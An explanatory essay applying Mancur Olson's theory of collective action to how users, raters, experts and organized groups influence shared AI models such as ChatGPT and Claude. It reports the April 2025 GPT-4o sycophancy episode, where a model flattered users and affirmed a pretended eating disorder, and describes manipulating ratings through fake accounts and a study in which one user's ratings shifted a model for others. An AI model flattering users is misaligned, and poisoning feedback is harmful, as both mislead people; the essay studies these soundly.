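# Collective Action and Organized Minorities: Who Can Steer an AI Model Shared by Millions

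## How people's input reaches a shared AI model

A shared AI is one AI model, or one set of rules for it, that serves a large number of people. The best-known example is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Such a model needs defaults, the ways it behaves when nobody has asked for anything else. No set of defaults will please everyone, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference".

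People outside the developer (the company that trains and runs the model) have some say over the model's defaults. The main input channels, or routes by which they can affect how the model behaves, are ratings by ordinary users, the work of paid raters, public consultation on the developer's written rules, advice from invited experts, text that people publish in places models learn from or search, and pressure through the press, the courts and legislators. In some channels, influence depends on how many people take a position, and in others on the reasons they give. The difference matters to an organized minority, a group that is small relative to all users and whose members coordinate what they tell the developer or the model.

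Personal settings change answers only for the user who sets them, so they are not an input channel in this sense. For example, one user's custom instructions asking for short answers don't shorten anyone else's.

### Ratings and preference tuning

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One person's click can change the answers a stranger gets because every user's conversation runs on the same parameters, the very large set of numbers inside the model. The developer first sets these numbers by training the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then adjusts them by training it on example answers written by people or existing models. The next stage, preference tuning, makes the model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. *Expanding on what we missed with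 sycophancy* (2025) outlines OpenAI's procedure.

1. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write answers.
2. The developer scores each answer with several "reward signals": whether it is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, whether users like it.
3. The developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
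4. After many rounds the company tests the result and, if satisfied, releases it to everyone.

The effect of users' feedback depends heavily on how the developer combines the signals. In the simplest scheme, an answer's total score is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal. Suppose a user submits a poor business plan and the model could give a frank or a flattering reply. In this invented example, the frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has nine-tenths of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the developer makes the weights equal, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though users' ratings have not changed.

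Ratings count clicks rather than people, and the developer decides how much weight each click gets. A thumbs-down does not record the user's reason.

Paid raters also contribute to training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists "human trainers" among the people whose material goes into its models. Such workers may write example answers or compare answers that the model has produced. The developer writes their instructions, so their scores measure how well an answer fits those instructions more than what the raters themselves would like. The developer still adds up the scores, but because it hires and instructs the raters, an outside group has no easy way to influence the result.

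### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, the model that then supplied ChatGPT's answers. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they told it. Many posted screenshots. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* collected examples. One user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats, and the model reassured them. Another, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and got them.

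OpenAI traced the fault to its own training. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback, which sometimes favors agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

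Users' approval counted a second time when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. The company had run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy that could have settled the matter, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

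OpenAI's account is good evidence that user ratings enter training, since the company was explaining its own mistake, but it is much weaker evidence of how far ratings alone can move a model. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, made several changes at once, and did not publish how much weight each one had. Nobody had organized the ratings. Each person who clicked thumbs-up had presumably just enjoyed a pleasant answer, and together their clicks helped produce a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

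Among its remedies, OpenAI promised to block future launches over bad behavior even when A/B results look good, which takes some power away from the majority of users. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback, which may give volunteers extra influence.

### What developers disclose about ratings

By default, OpenAI may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations, though users can opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out rates an answer, the company may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, so the ratings that reach training come largely from private consumers. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation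 for up to five years and may train models on it after separating it from the user's ID.

Neither notice covers how much weight a rating gets or how the company checks that a hundred ratings came from a hundred people. Anthropic's separation of ratings from user IDs protects privacy, but it would also make that check harder unless the company does it first. Outsiders can't supply the missing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open AI developers are, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* listed how people use the models among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, rated developers' progress on sharing user feedback over 2025–2026 as "Moderate",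 for the leaders and the rest alike.

### Written rules, public consultation and invited experts

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents on how the companies' models should behave. They matter for training as well as for public relations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) stated in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Fortune (2026) reported that Claude criticizes and revises its own answers during training using written principles, so Anthropic does not depend on human feedback alone. Someone who gets a sentence into such a document may therefore influence the model more than a great many feedback clicks could.

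Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists four regular sources of changes: public feedback, problems that staff find, changes in safety policy, and new products. Public feedback arrives through feedback forms, published criticism and organized consultations.

The best-documented consultation dates from August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries rather than letting anyone take part. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained the rankings, without reading OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time,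 and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers then used the participants' written reasons to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules, and a model attempted the same task in parallel. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, on grounds that participants had never considered, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. The more authority a rule had, the less likely they were to change it. OpenAI chose both the prompts and the outcome, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

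OpenAI also accepts comments from anyone. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, regrouped the rules around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that the company invited the public to comment on those values and the trade-offs between them. People can make an argument in a comment, which they can't do with a click, but a comment takes an evening to write and few ChatGPT users will write one.

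Invited experts can give a developer their input more directly. More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on Claude's constitution, including a California judge, a Vatican official and two members of Harvard's law faculty, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). In this kind of review, the developer weighs reasons instead of counting votes, but it also chooses whose reasons it hears, as it does with the standing councils that some companies set up. One of the reviewers, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not claim that its constitution flows "from the governed". Writers at Lawfare, a legal publication, left open whether those who examine the document will ever have real authority to amend it.

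### Published text

People also shape a model by writing text that is later used to train it or that it finds through web search. OpenAI trains on freely accessible web pages, including public forums and blogs, and on material from data partners. It filters out hate speech, adult content and spam, and tries to remove duplicates. Website owners can block its crawler. A chatbot that searches the web can also use a page while composing an answer, so the page can influence users without any retraining.

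Influence through this channel depends on how much of people's text remains after filtering, not on how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. One person who posts every day therefore contributes far more than a thousand people who never post. The developer chooses the sites and filters, and when text reaches the model through search, the ranking of results also matters.

### Pressure from outside

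Public complaints work by threatening a company's reputation, sales or legal position. In April 2025 the screenshots spread while OpenAI was watching its own usage data, and the company later thanked "everyone who's spoken up". It is hard to tell how much the complaints hastened the reversal, because OpenAI mentioned user feedback and internal signals together.

Legislators can put public pressure on a developer. When Google was late to publish the technical documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model, British lawmakers criticized the company over its public commitments to release it, according to Stanford HAI. That pressure concerned a document about the model, not the model's answers. A statute or court order could also govern the answers, which would take the decision away from the developer. Legislatures hear arguments and then vote, while courts weigh the arguments of the parties. The law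 in some jurisdictions also lets individuals object to a model's use of their personal information, and OpenAI weighs each request against interests such as freedom of expression.

### Why a shared rule is a collective good

A collective good is a benefit that every member of a group enjoys whether or not they helped obtain it. Clean air is the usual example, and a rule in a shared AI works the same way. Free riding is enjoying such a good while leaving others to obtain it.

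Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without first being asked to justify the business ethically. Suppose health campaigners want the model to open every such answer with a warning. If they succeed, everyone who shares their view benefits, including people who never wrote a comment or clicked a button, so each supporter can reason that the others will do the work. People who find the warning preachy would get it too and be worse off, but they also have a reason to leave the objecting to others.

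A rule burdens the people who disagree with it more when they can't override it. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no user can switch off, from defaults, which a user can override with a one-sentence request. People may have no need to compete over some questions, because each user can have their own version. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing, as Infobae reported, that the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences.

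### Advocacy, manipulation and the question of who bends the model

Advocacy means openly pressing a view one holds. A health charity is advocating when it asks its members to write to OpenAI in their own names and explain why the tobacco warning matters, however well it coordinates them. Manipulation means distorting a channel through false reports, false identities or hidden coordination. A tobacco company is manipulating the channel when it pays a contractor to run 300 accounts that pose as separate customers and give a thumbs-down to every answer that mentions cancer.

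Acceptable influence depends on honesty rather than on the number of people involved, which makes the limit hard to enforce. In the training data, an insincere thumbs-down from a contractor looks the same as a sincere one from a user. People reading written comments have more to go on, though one person can write 300 different comments.

Bending a shared AI means pulling its behavior for everyone away from what most users would choose on reflection, whether by honest means or not. Coalitions are obvious candidates to do this if the economist Mancur Olson was right that small groups with much at stake organize more easily than large groups with little. Lone individuals may also be able to do it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory test on a small model that a single user's prompts and ratings could change its answers for others, although developers had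 assumed that pooling many people's ratings would dilute any one person's. Bending can also happen without a coalition or a lone individual behind it, as in the April 2025 episode, when the push came from ordinary users acting separately and from a company that gave their clicks too much weight.

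## The view that small organized groups will outweigh the passive majority

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people in a large group will not necessarily act together to advance a shared interest, even when they all want the same thing and agree on how to get it. Political scientists before him had commonly assumed that they would. David Truman, for example, expected a group to organize once something threatened its members. If Olson was right, the defaults of a shared AI should drift toward what a few people with a lot at stake want, while a majority that stands to lose more in total stays quiet.

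He assumed that people weigh the drawbacks of an action against its benefits. A user who ignores a consultation on a chatbot's rules may care about the outcome and still be acting sensibly, because her comment will almost certainly not decide it and the result will apply to her whether or not she comments.

### When one member will pay the whole cost

Olson began with the simplest way a group can get a collective good, which is for one member to buy it for everybody. Let V_g be the value of the good to the whole group and V_i its value to one member. That member's share of the group's gain is F_i = V_i / V_g. If obtaining the good costs C in total, a member gains by paying for all of it when

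F_i > C / V_g

Multiplying both sides by V_g gives V_i > C, so the member pays if her own gain exceeds the entire cost. Writing the condition in shares makes the effect of group size easier to see. If a group of equal members doubles in size while its total gain stays the same, each member's share halves but C/V_g doesn't change.

Suppose a shared AI assistant adds a warning whenever it discusses a certain dietary supplement, which ten companies sell. If the developer drops the warning, each company gains $200,000 a year, and fifty million users lose an average of 10 cents each a year, mostly on pills they would otherwise not have bought. A campaign to persuade the developer costs $50,000.

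The sellers stand to gain $2 million between them, so C / V_g is 0.025. Each seller's share is 0.1, four times what the test requires. One company could pay for the whole campaign and still be $150,000 ahead after a year, and the other nine would gain $200,000 each without contributing. The users stand to lose $5 million, so if a campaign to keep the warning also costs $50,000, their threshold is only 0.01, lower than the sellers'. But each user's share is one fifty-millionth, so no user has reason to spend $50,000 to save 10 cents. The warning is removed, which leaves sellers and users together $3 million a year worse off.

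The formula assumes that the campaign will succeed. If a seller thinks it has a probability p of working, she should compare p × $200,000 with $50,000. Counting only the first year's gains, she will keep her money if p is below one in four. Uncertainty about how a developer decides therefore discourages coalitions too, though it would have to be extreme before a seller had as little reason to contribute as a user.

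Even a group that does act will usually do less than its members would like. Suppose another $20,000 of campaigning would add $100,000 to the ten sellers' joint gain. Together they should spend it, but a seller acting alone would get only $10,000 back. Olson showed that a member stops paying at the point where F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT, where T is the amount of the good, V_g is the group's gain, C is the cost and F_i is her share of the gain. At that point, her share of the next bit of gain just covers its cost. The group as a whole would want to continue until dV_g/dT = dC/dT. The members can close the gap if they agree that each will pay the same share of the extra cost as she gets of the extra benefit.

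The burden also falls unevenly. A company with half the market would gain $1 million if the warning were removed, and it would pay for the campaign while its smaller competitors benefited without contributing. It could threaten to stop, but its competitors would know that it had the most to lose. Olson called this a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

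Olson sorted groups by whether any member has a reason to act. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the group is small enough that members notice when someone stops contributing. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so nobody reacts if she withholds it.

The supplement sellers can fall into any of these types, depending on how many companies share the same $2 million gain.

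| Group | Gain or loss for each member | Fewest members whose stakes cover $50,000 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sellers | $200,000 | 1 | Privileged |
| 100 sellers | $20,000 | 3 | Intermediate |
| 10,000 sellers | $200 | 250 | Latent |
| 50 million users | $0.10 | 500,000 | Latent |

If the sellers are all equal, the group stops being privileged at 40 sellers, because each one's gain then only equals the price of the campaign. Olson thought a privileged group would probably get its collective good, although its members might wait a while for one another to act. An intermediate group might or might not get its good, and he thought no general theory could settle which. A latent group would get nothing unless its members had a reason to contribute other than the good itself.

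Olson argued that whether competing companies will work together depends on what they are after. Dropping the warning benefits each seller without taking anything from the others, so they will welcome anyone who helps. Olson called this kind of good inclusive. A high market price is different, because only so many sales can be made at that price and each company wants the others gone. By the same reasoning, sellers should find it easy to lobby together against a warning but hard to lobby together over which brand the assistant mentions first, since only one can be first.

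Large groups are also harder to organize. A group that can't rely on a single payer has to find its members, get them to agree on who pays what, and usually hire someone to run things. Olson argued that the total cost of organizing rises with the number of people, even if the cost per head falls, and that a group has to cover a minimum cost before it gets anything. To raise $50,000 at 10 cents each, the users would need half a million contributors, and the fee for processing each card payment might well exceed the payment.

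### Whether large groups really do worse

Critics accepted the case of the user with 10 cents at stake but doubted that it describes most large groups. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell looked back on a decade of their own work. They agreed with Olson that calculating people don't make contributions that have no noticeable effect, but disagreed that every member of a large group must be in that position.

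Part of Oliver and Marwell's argument concerns jointness of supply, which means that a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. This is almost perfectly true of a rule in a shared AI, because keeping the warning costs as much for fifty million users as for fifty. The rest of the argument concerns differences between members. Even if the average loss is 10 cents, a few people may care enormously. Suppose one user lost a son to a contaminated supplement and would give $60,000 to keep the warning. She passes Olson's test, so the fifty million users are a privileged group after all. Oliver and Marwell found that a larger group can sometimes obtain a good with fewer contributors than a smaller one, because it is more likely to include someone like her.

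Olson considered this possibility in a long footnote but called it empirically trivial, because the goods large groups want generally cost far more than any one member would gain from them. That was a reasonable assumption for tariffs and national legislation. It is less safe for a shared AI, where the good may be one sentence in a developer's rulebook.

A defender of Olson can accept all this and still keep most of Olson's conclusion. The bereaved mother has a concentrated interest, and if she succeeds, it is because she cared much more than other users did. She may also want a sterner warning than they would choose. Oliver and Marwell's critical mass theory gives more reason to expect that somebody will act on behalf of a large group, but that person will not be typical of it.

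Oliver and Marwell also asked how contributions turn into results, a relationship they called the production function. Sometimes the first contributions achieve the most. One careful comment may make a developer notice a contradiction in its rules, and the thousandth comment on the same point adds little. In such cases a few people supply the good and the rest ride free. In other cases the early contributions achieve nothing by themselves. A protest outside a company's office may go unreported until several hundred people turn up, after which each newcomer adds to the pressure. Starting such a protest is very hard, but a few committed people who make the early contributions can bring in many others. So Olson's theory should describe written comments better than it describes protest.

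Marwell's experiments gave critics a more direct reason for doubt. He let high school students pay into a fund that he would double and then divide equally among the whole group, contributors or not. They contributed much more than economic theory implied, although less than would have been best for the group. Only graduate students in economics behaved as Olson's argument implied. The experiments show that people free ride less than they could when they face a clear choice. They are weaker evidence about chatbot users, most of whom will never hear that a rule is under discussion.

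Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray made a more technical objection in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). Olson's conclusion depends partly on each additional unit of effort being equally hard for a person to supply. Esteban and Ray argued that effort usually gets harder as a person does more of it. For example, the fortieth hour spent on a campaign in a week is harder to find than the first. A large group can spread the work so thinly that everyone does only the easy part.

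A simplified version shows how this changes the result. Suppose effort a costs a member a²/2, so that one more unit costs her a, and that n members equally divide a prize of fixed total value V. Each works until the extra cost equals her extra expected gain, kV/n, where k is a constant. Total effort is then n × kV/n = kV. The n cancels out, so large and small groups exert the same total effort, even though each member of a large group gets a smaller share of the prize. If costs rise more steeply than this, the large group does better. It also does better when the good has jointness of supply, as is the case for a rule in a shared AI, because the value to each member no longer shrinks as n increases.

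Paul Pecorino and Akram Temimi replied in 2008 that the result depends on people being able to start taking part with almost no effort. If taking part requires even a small fixed effort, such as finding out that a consultation exists and reading the question, people with tiny stakes don't do it, and a large enough group can fail again when its members have to divide the benefit. Where the benefit has jointness of supply, the fixed effort matters less, but it still stops anyone whose own stake isn't worth it. A few minutes' reading is enough to stop a user with 10 cents at stake. Much of the disagreement between Olson's defenders and those who think easy online participation has made his theory obsolete is about how large this fixed effort is.

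### Selective incentives and lobbying as a by-product

Workers, farmers and doctors are large groups, yet they all had strong lobbies in the America that Olson described. He explained this by selective incentives, which are private rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Taxes are the most familiar example. Olson pointed out that no major modern state had been able to fund itself through voluntary payments, despite patriotism and the obvious value of law and order. Private organizations that represent large groups need something that works like a tax.

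Unions had the closed shop, which made membership a condition of employment. Farm organizations got most of their members through cooperatives and insurance companies. According to Olson's economics dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), they deducted their dues from the rebates these businesses paid to farmers. The American Medical Association gave its members help with malpractice suits, educational conferences, and journals they needed. In one survey, 89 percent of Michigan doctors received its main journal. University professors had an association too, but separate learned societies ran their conferences and published their journals. Olson thought this was probably the main reason professors never gained anything like the doctors' political power.

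He concluded that the large economic lobbies are by-products of organizations that people join for other benefits. These organizations spend part of their members' dues on lobbying. An organization that only lobbied for a large group would have no private benefit to offer and no legal way to compel anyone to join.

Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, pointed to a gap in this reasoning, which is that somebody has to pay for the selective incentive. Paying for it is itself a contribution to a collective good, so the free rider problem applies there too. For example, if a new association of chatbot users offered free legal advice to everyone who wrote to OpenAI, someone would first have to fund the advice.

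The by-product theory partly fills the gap. Doctors paid for a journal because they wanted to read it, and the journal's profits, much of them from drug companies' advertisements, could fund the lobbying without anyone volunteering. By itself, this doesn't explain why a competitor didn't sell doctors the same services for less, without the lobbying. Olson conceded that a perfectly competitive market would leave no surplus to spend, but replied that most markets are not perfectly competitive, and that lobbying can pay for itself by winning policies that favor the organization's business side. So the theory works best for organizations that control something their members can't easily get elsewhere, such as a professional license or a publication with no substitute.

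It also means that such bodies may not speak for their members. People who join for the insurance may stay even when they dislike the organization's politics, and Olson noted that this leaves leaders free to take positions their members would not. One doctor, whose name was left out of the record, complained to a congressional committee that the association's headquarters had no idea what the average physician wanted for his patients.

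Some people can get selective incentives much more easily than others. In his dictionary entry, Olson observed that consumers, taxpayers, the poor and the unemployed mostly belong to no organization that works for them. The unemployed, for example, have no workplace where membership could be a condition of employment. He also noted that doctors and lawyers usually organized before unions did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. He thought collective action therefore tends to favor people who are already well off.

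### How existing advocacy bodies can take up AI

The by-product theory matters for shared AI because most of the organizations that might pressure a developer already exist. Olson observed that a group organized for some other purpose is already meeting the costs of organization, which are a large part of what keeps a latent group from acting.

The supplement campaign would cost $50,000 if somebody had to hire consultants and start from nothing. But a patients' charity with twenty employees already has a policy officer, doctors on its advisory board, a mailing list and reporters who return its calls. Assigning the policy officer to the supplement warning for a month might cost the charity $8,000, which would come from money donated for patient care. None of the fifty million users has to contribute, or even know that the warning is in danger. Sellers have the same advantage through their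 trade association.

Who gets a defender in this way depends on which organizations existed before chatbots did. Patients, parents, publishers, religious congregations and licensed professions have organizations with staff who can add AI to their work. People who find warnings tiresome have no such organization, and neither do people who use a chatbot mainly for company. This could make a shared AI more cautious on subjects that established organizations watch, because an extra warning or refusal helps the organization's cause and takes a few seconds of every other user's time. This is an inference from Olson's theory, and the supplement example shows that a concentrated commercial interest can push toward less caution.

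Olson built his theory for organizations with economic aims and said that it was not especially useful for philanthropic or religious ones, whose supporters often give without expecting anything back. He published it in the mid-1960s, as the civil rights and antiwar movements were drawing in large numbers of people who had little private reason to take part. Many disputes over AI defaults, such as those over political or sexual content, are more like those movements than disputes over tariffs. Applying Olson's theory to them means replacing dollars with strength of feeling. The calculation works the same way, but strength of feeling is harder to measure and need not be confined to small groups.

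### What the theory implies for each input channel

Rating an answer takes a second, so effort is hardly a factor. Olson's reasoning still bears on why people click: they do it because they liked or disliked what they read, not to preserve a warning for fifty million strangers. Their clicks can still reach training, as happened in April 2025, so a coalition has to outweigh many unplanned ratings. Suppose one user in a thousand rates an answer that carries the supplement warning, for a total of 50,000 ratings a year. If the ten sellers have 500 employees each, every employee would have to click ten times to match that. Having a motive therefore gives a coalition less of an advantage with ratings than elsewhere, unless it targets questions that few other people ask or the developer gives its clicks extra weight.

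**Paid raters.** A coalition would do better to work on the raters' instructions than on the raters, which means persuading the developer's staff.

When OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people for its consultation, it did the organizing that a latent group would otherwise have to do for itself, such as finding participants and deciding who would go first. A panel like this should be the hardest channel for a coalition to dominate, but it doesn't entirely remove the incentive problem. Olson remarked that people in a large meeting tend not to study the issues, because each of them will have little effect on a decision that affects all of them equally. A panelist with one voice in a thousand has the same reason to rely on first impressions.

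Olson's theory applies to open comments almost exactly as he wrote it. A user who values an evening at $100 and spends one writing a comment on the supplement rule gives up a thousand times her own stake in it. A seller who pays a lawyer $5,000 for a much better comment spends 2.5 percent of one year's gain. The developer may promise to weigh reasons instead of counting submissions, but it can only weigh the reasons it receives.

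When a developer invites a dozen or so experts, those whose employers pay for their time can accept most easily. Small groups like this also fit Olson's account of which groups get things done. He cited research by John James, who found that in a large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. This is evidence about committees in general and doesn't show that outsiders can capture one.

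To sell their products, companies write product pages, press releases and answers to common questions. When a model trains on those pages or finds them in a search, the companies influence it as a by-product of marketing. Satisfied users of rival products rarely write anything.

Olson had in mind outside pressure such as lobbying legislators and going to court, which is too expensive for nearly everyone with a small stake. Giberson (2010) relayed an American example in which a football team spent $4 million lobbying for public money for a stadium, while its opponents raised $20,000. The gap fits Olson's argument, but bloggers picked the case because it illustrated his point so well.

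### Opponents, allies and users who don't notice

Olson also offered broader evidence about business lobbies. An official index of registered lobbying in the late 1940s listed 1,247 organizations, excluding Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures fit the idea that industries with few firms organize easily, but they also fit the simpler idea that businesses have more money. They don't measure how often the lobbies succeeded.

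The economist Gary Becker gave a reason to expect less one-sided victories. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he treated politics as a contest in which both winners and losers can spend money on pressure. When a policy wastes resources, the losers lose more than the winners gain, so they have more at stake. The supplement campaign costs users $5 million and brings the sellers $2 million, so by this reasoning it should meet strong resistance.

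A follower of Olson would answer that the $5 million creates no resistance until someone can collect part of it. Becker's own theory includes free riding, which makes pressure harder to produce, and he held that a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its opponents. Ten sellers can do this by watching each other, which fifty million users can't do. He also concluded that groups that win subsidies tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for them, which brings him close to Olson on this case. His argument adds a limit on a coalition's power. As the sellers ask for more, the harm to each user rises until suing becomes worthwhile for someone. A coalition should therefore find it fairly easy to remove a warning that saves people a dime and much harder to remove one that prevents deaths.

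The strongest counterexamples are diffuse interests that won. Gunnar Trumbull collected such cases in *Strength in Numbers*, noting that retirees, patients and consumers have all secured representation. In *The logic of collective action* (Resilience, 2013), the activist David Bollier relays four reasons for this from Jonathan Rauch's review of the book. Each has a counterpart in the supplement case.

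The public tends to trust a weak and scattered group because it looks less self-interested. A developer that receives one letter from a supplement company and one from a patient may well trust the patient's more. People also act out of conviction when money doesn't motivate them, as the bereaved mother did. Diffuse interests can also find allies among concentrated ones, as consumers have when they sided with exporters against trade barriers. A company that sells a safer alternative to the supplement would gain from the warning and might pay to defend it.

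The remaining reason, which bears most directly on AI, is that people in authority sometimes take up a cause without anyone having mobilized for it. Franklin Roosevelt started a federal pension program before retired people thought of themselves as a political group. OpenAI likewise withdrew its sycophantic update without an association of users demanding it. A developer also has a commercial reason to care about the majority, since its customers can leave. Bollier himself went further and argued that the web has almost eliminated the barriers to organizing.

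Olson's defenders can reply that each of these routes depends on something the users do not control. An ally turns up only if some concentrated interest happens to agree with them, and an official helps only if she chooses to. Customers won't abandon an assistant over 10 cents a year, and they may not even know what they have lost. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann attributed the success of narrow interests more to information than to free riding. In her account, people judge a politician mainly by how she treats the interest closest to them, so favoring a small, attentive group loses a politician little support from everyone else. A supplement seller will check every week whether the assistant still gives the warning, but a user who never sees the warning has no reason to complain. Flattery was different because it showed up in every conversation and people could post examples of it.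 Trumbull's cases refute the claim that diffuse interests always lose, but they don't show how often those interests win when the harm is hard to see.

### What could prove this view wrong

Anyone testing Olson's theory on AI has to measure the stakes before looking at the result. Oliver observed that Olson came close to defining a large group as one whose members' contributions go unnoticed, which would make his theory true by definition. Olson rejected that definition and treated the point as an empirical claim. If a group of users wins a change and an analyst concludes from this that the group was privileged, she has not tested the theory.

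With that precaution, the view makes testable predictions about AI input. Most of the substantive submissions to an open comment period should come from organizations or from people with an unusual personal stake, and most of the organizations should be older than the chatbots they comment on. If ordinary users with little at stake wrote most of the submissions that led to changes, the theory would be wrong about the channel where it should hold most strongly.

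Changes that give a lot to a few and take a little from everyone should also succeed more often than changes that do the reverse, if both take about the same money and effort to campaign for. Ten companies should press a developer harder than ten thousand companies sharing the same total gain. Researchers could check both claims if developers published who asked for each change to their rules.

A better test would put the same questions to a recruited panel and to an open comment period. A panel makes taking part much easier, so on Olson's account its answers should differ from the comments, and differ most on questions where a few people have much to gain and the rest have little to lose. If the two sets of answers matched on those questions, organized groups would be gaining no visible advantage from everyone else's passivity.

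Finally, *The Logic of Collective Action* implies that no large association of chatbot users should survive on dues alone. It would need a wealthy backer, some power to compel membership, or a private benefit such as insurance or legal help. A million people paying every year only for a say in how a shared AI behaves would be very hard to reconcile with the book's argument.

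## The view that cheap participation removes the organized groups' advantage

Olson wrote about people who would have to give up money or an evening to help their group. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer gives up neither, because the button is right below the answer and the developer's software adds her click to everyone else's. When taking part takes almost no time or money, people gain almost nothing by free riding, so the fifty million users who would lose from the removal of the supplement warning can outvote the ten sellers without an association or a wealthy patron.

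A less comfortable version of the view is that if participation is easy enough for one determined person to open hundreds of accounts, she doesn't need the majority or a coalition. In both versions, small groups lose the advantage Olson attributed to them.

### Olson's argument when messages cost almost nothing

Olson argued that small groups spend less on organizing, can see who has contributed, and can put pressure on members who haven't. Lupia and Sin (2003), in *Which Public Goods are Endangered?*, pointed out that his theory rests on assumptions about how people communicate. Those assumptions were uncontroversial when he wrote, but newer technology has made some of them false. Lupia and Sin concluded that this technology eliminates many of the small groups' organizational advantages.

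The case is strongest on organizing costs, which Olson expected to rise with the size of the group. With a rating button, the developer bears most of these costs. It has already gathered the users in one place, and it pays to collect their ratings because it wants the data, so no one has to recruit large numbers of small contributors.

It is more doubtful that computers make each person's contribution noticeable to the rest of the group. A computer can record who has contributed in a group of any size, and a petition site can list every signature. But only the developer sees who rated a chatbot's answer, so other users can't tell who never rates anything, just as members of a large group in 1965 couldn't tell who hadn't contributed.

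The same is largely true of social pressure. Members of a small group may contribute because they would be embarrassed not to, and social networks let friends apply a milder form of that pressure in groups of any size. But nobody is embarrassed about ignoring a rating button in a private conversation. Supporters of the view can answer that people don't need pressure to do something that takes five seconds. That may be right, but then their case about ratings depends almost entirely on how little effort rating takes.

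Lupia and Sin distinguished the collective efforts that new technology helps from those it hurts. Messages that are easy to send can hurt an effort because the recipient learns less about the senders. A company that gets 5,000 handwritten letters learns that 5,000 people cared enough to write them, but it learns much less from 5,000 identical e-mails. A group also has less hold over its members when they can leave for another group in a minute.

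*Reconceptualizing Collective Action in the Contemporary Media Environment* (Bimber, Flanagin and Stohl, 2005) describes a 1999 campaign against the German tire maker Continental. After workers on several continents sent electronic postcards to its headquarters, the company agreed to its first general wage increase in over a decade. A union leader dismissed mass e-mailing as a fancy name for annoying people, and Continental's managers said the e-mails had no effect on the outcome. There was also a strike, so the case can't show how much the postcards mattered.

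### Contributing without deciding to

Olson's theory of free riding assumes that people decide whether to contribute or leave it to others. Bimber and colleagues argued that many people online contribute without making that decision. They post a complaint or a list of useful links for their own reasons, and a search engine later makes it useful to strangers. Bimber and colleagues therefore described collective action as people moving something from private life into public view. Olson's theory applies when this takes enough money or effort that people stop to weigh it, but when it takes almost none, they may do it without weighing anything.

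In one of their examples, the Libertarian Party, which had only 40,000 members in the United States, started an e-mail protest in 1999 against a proposed change to banking privacy rules. People forwarded the message to friends and colleagues, and the agencies received about 250,000 messages, roughly six for every party member. The traditional media hardly covered the campaign. The party never saw most of the people's address lists, and Bimber and colleagues thought this was probably why people were willing to use them.

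The case shows how far a message can travel when forwarding it takes almost no effort, but it is less clear that the case counts against Olson. A small organized group chose the issue, wrote the appeal and picked the target, and easy participation amplified its message. A supplement company could use forwarding in the same way.

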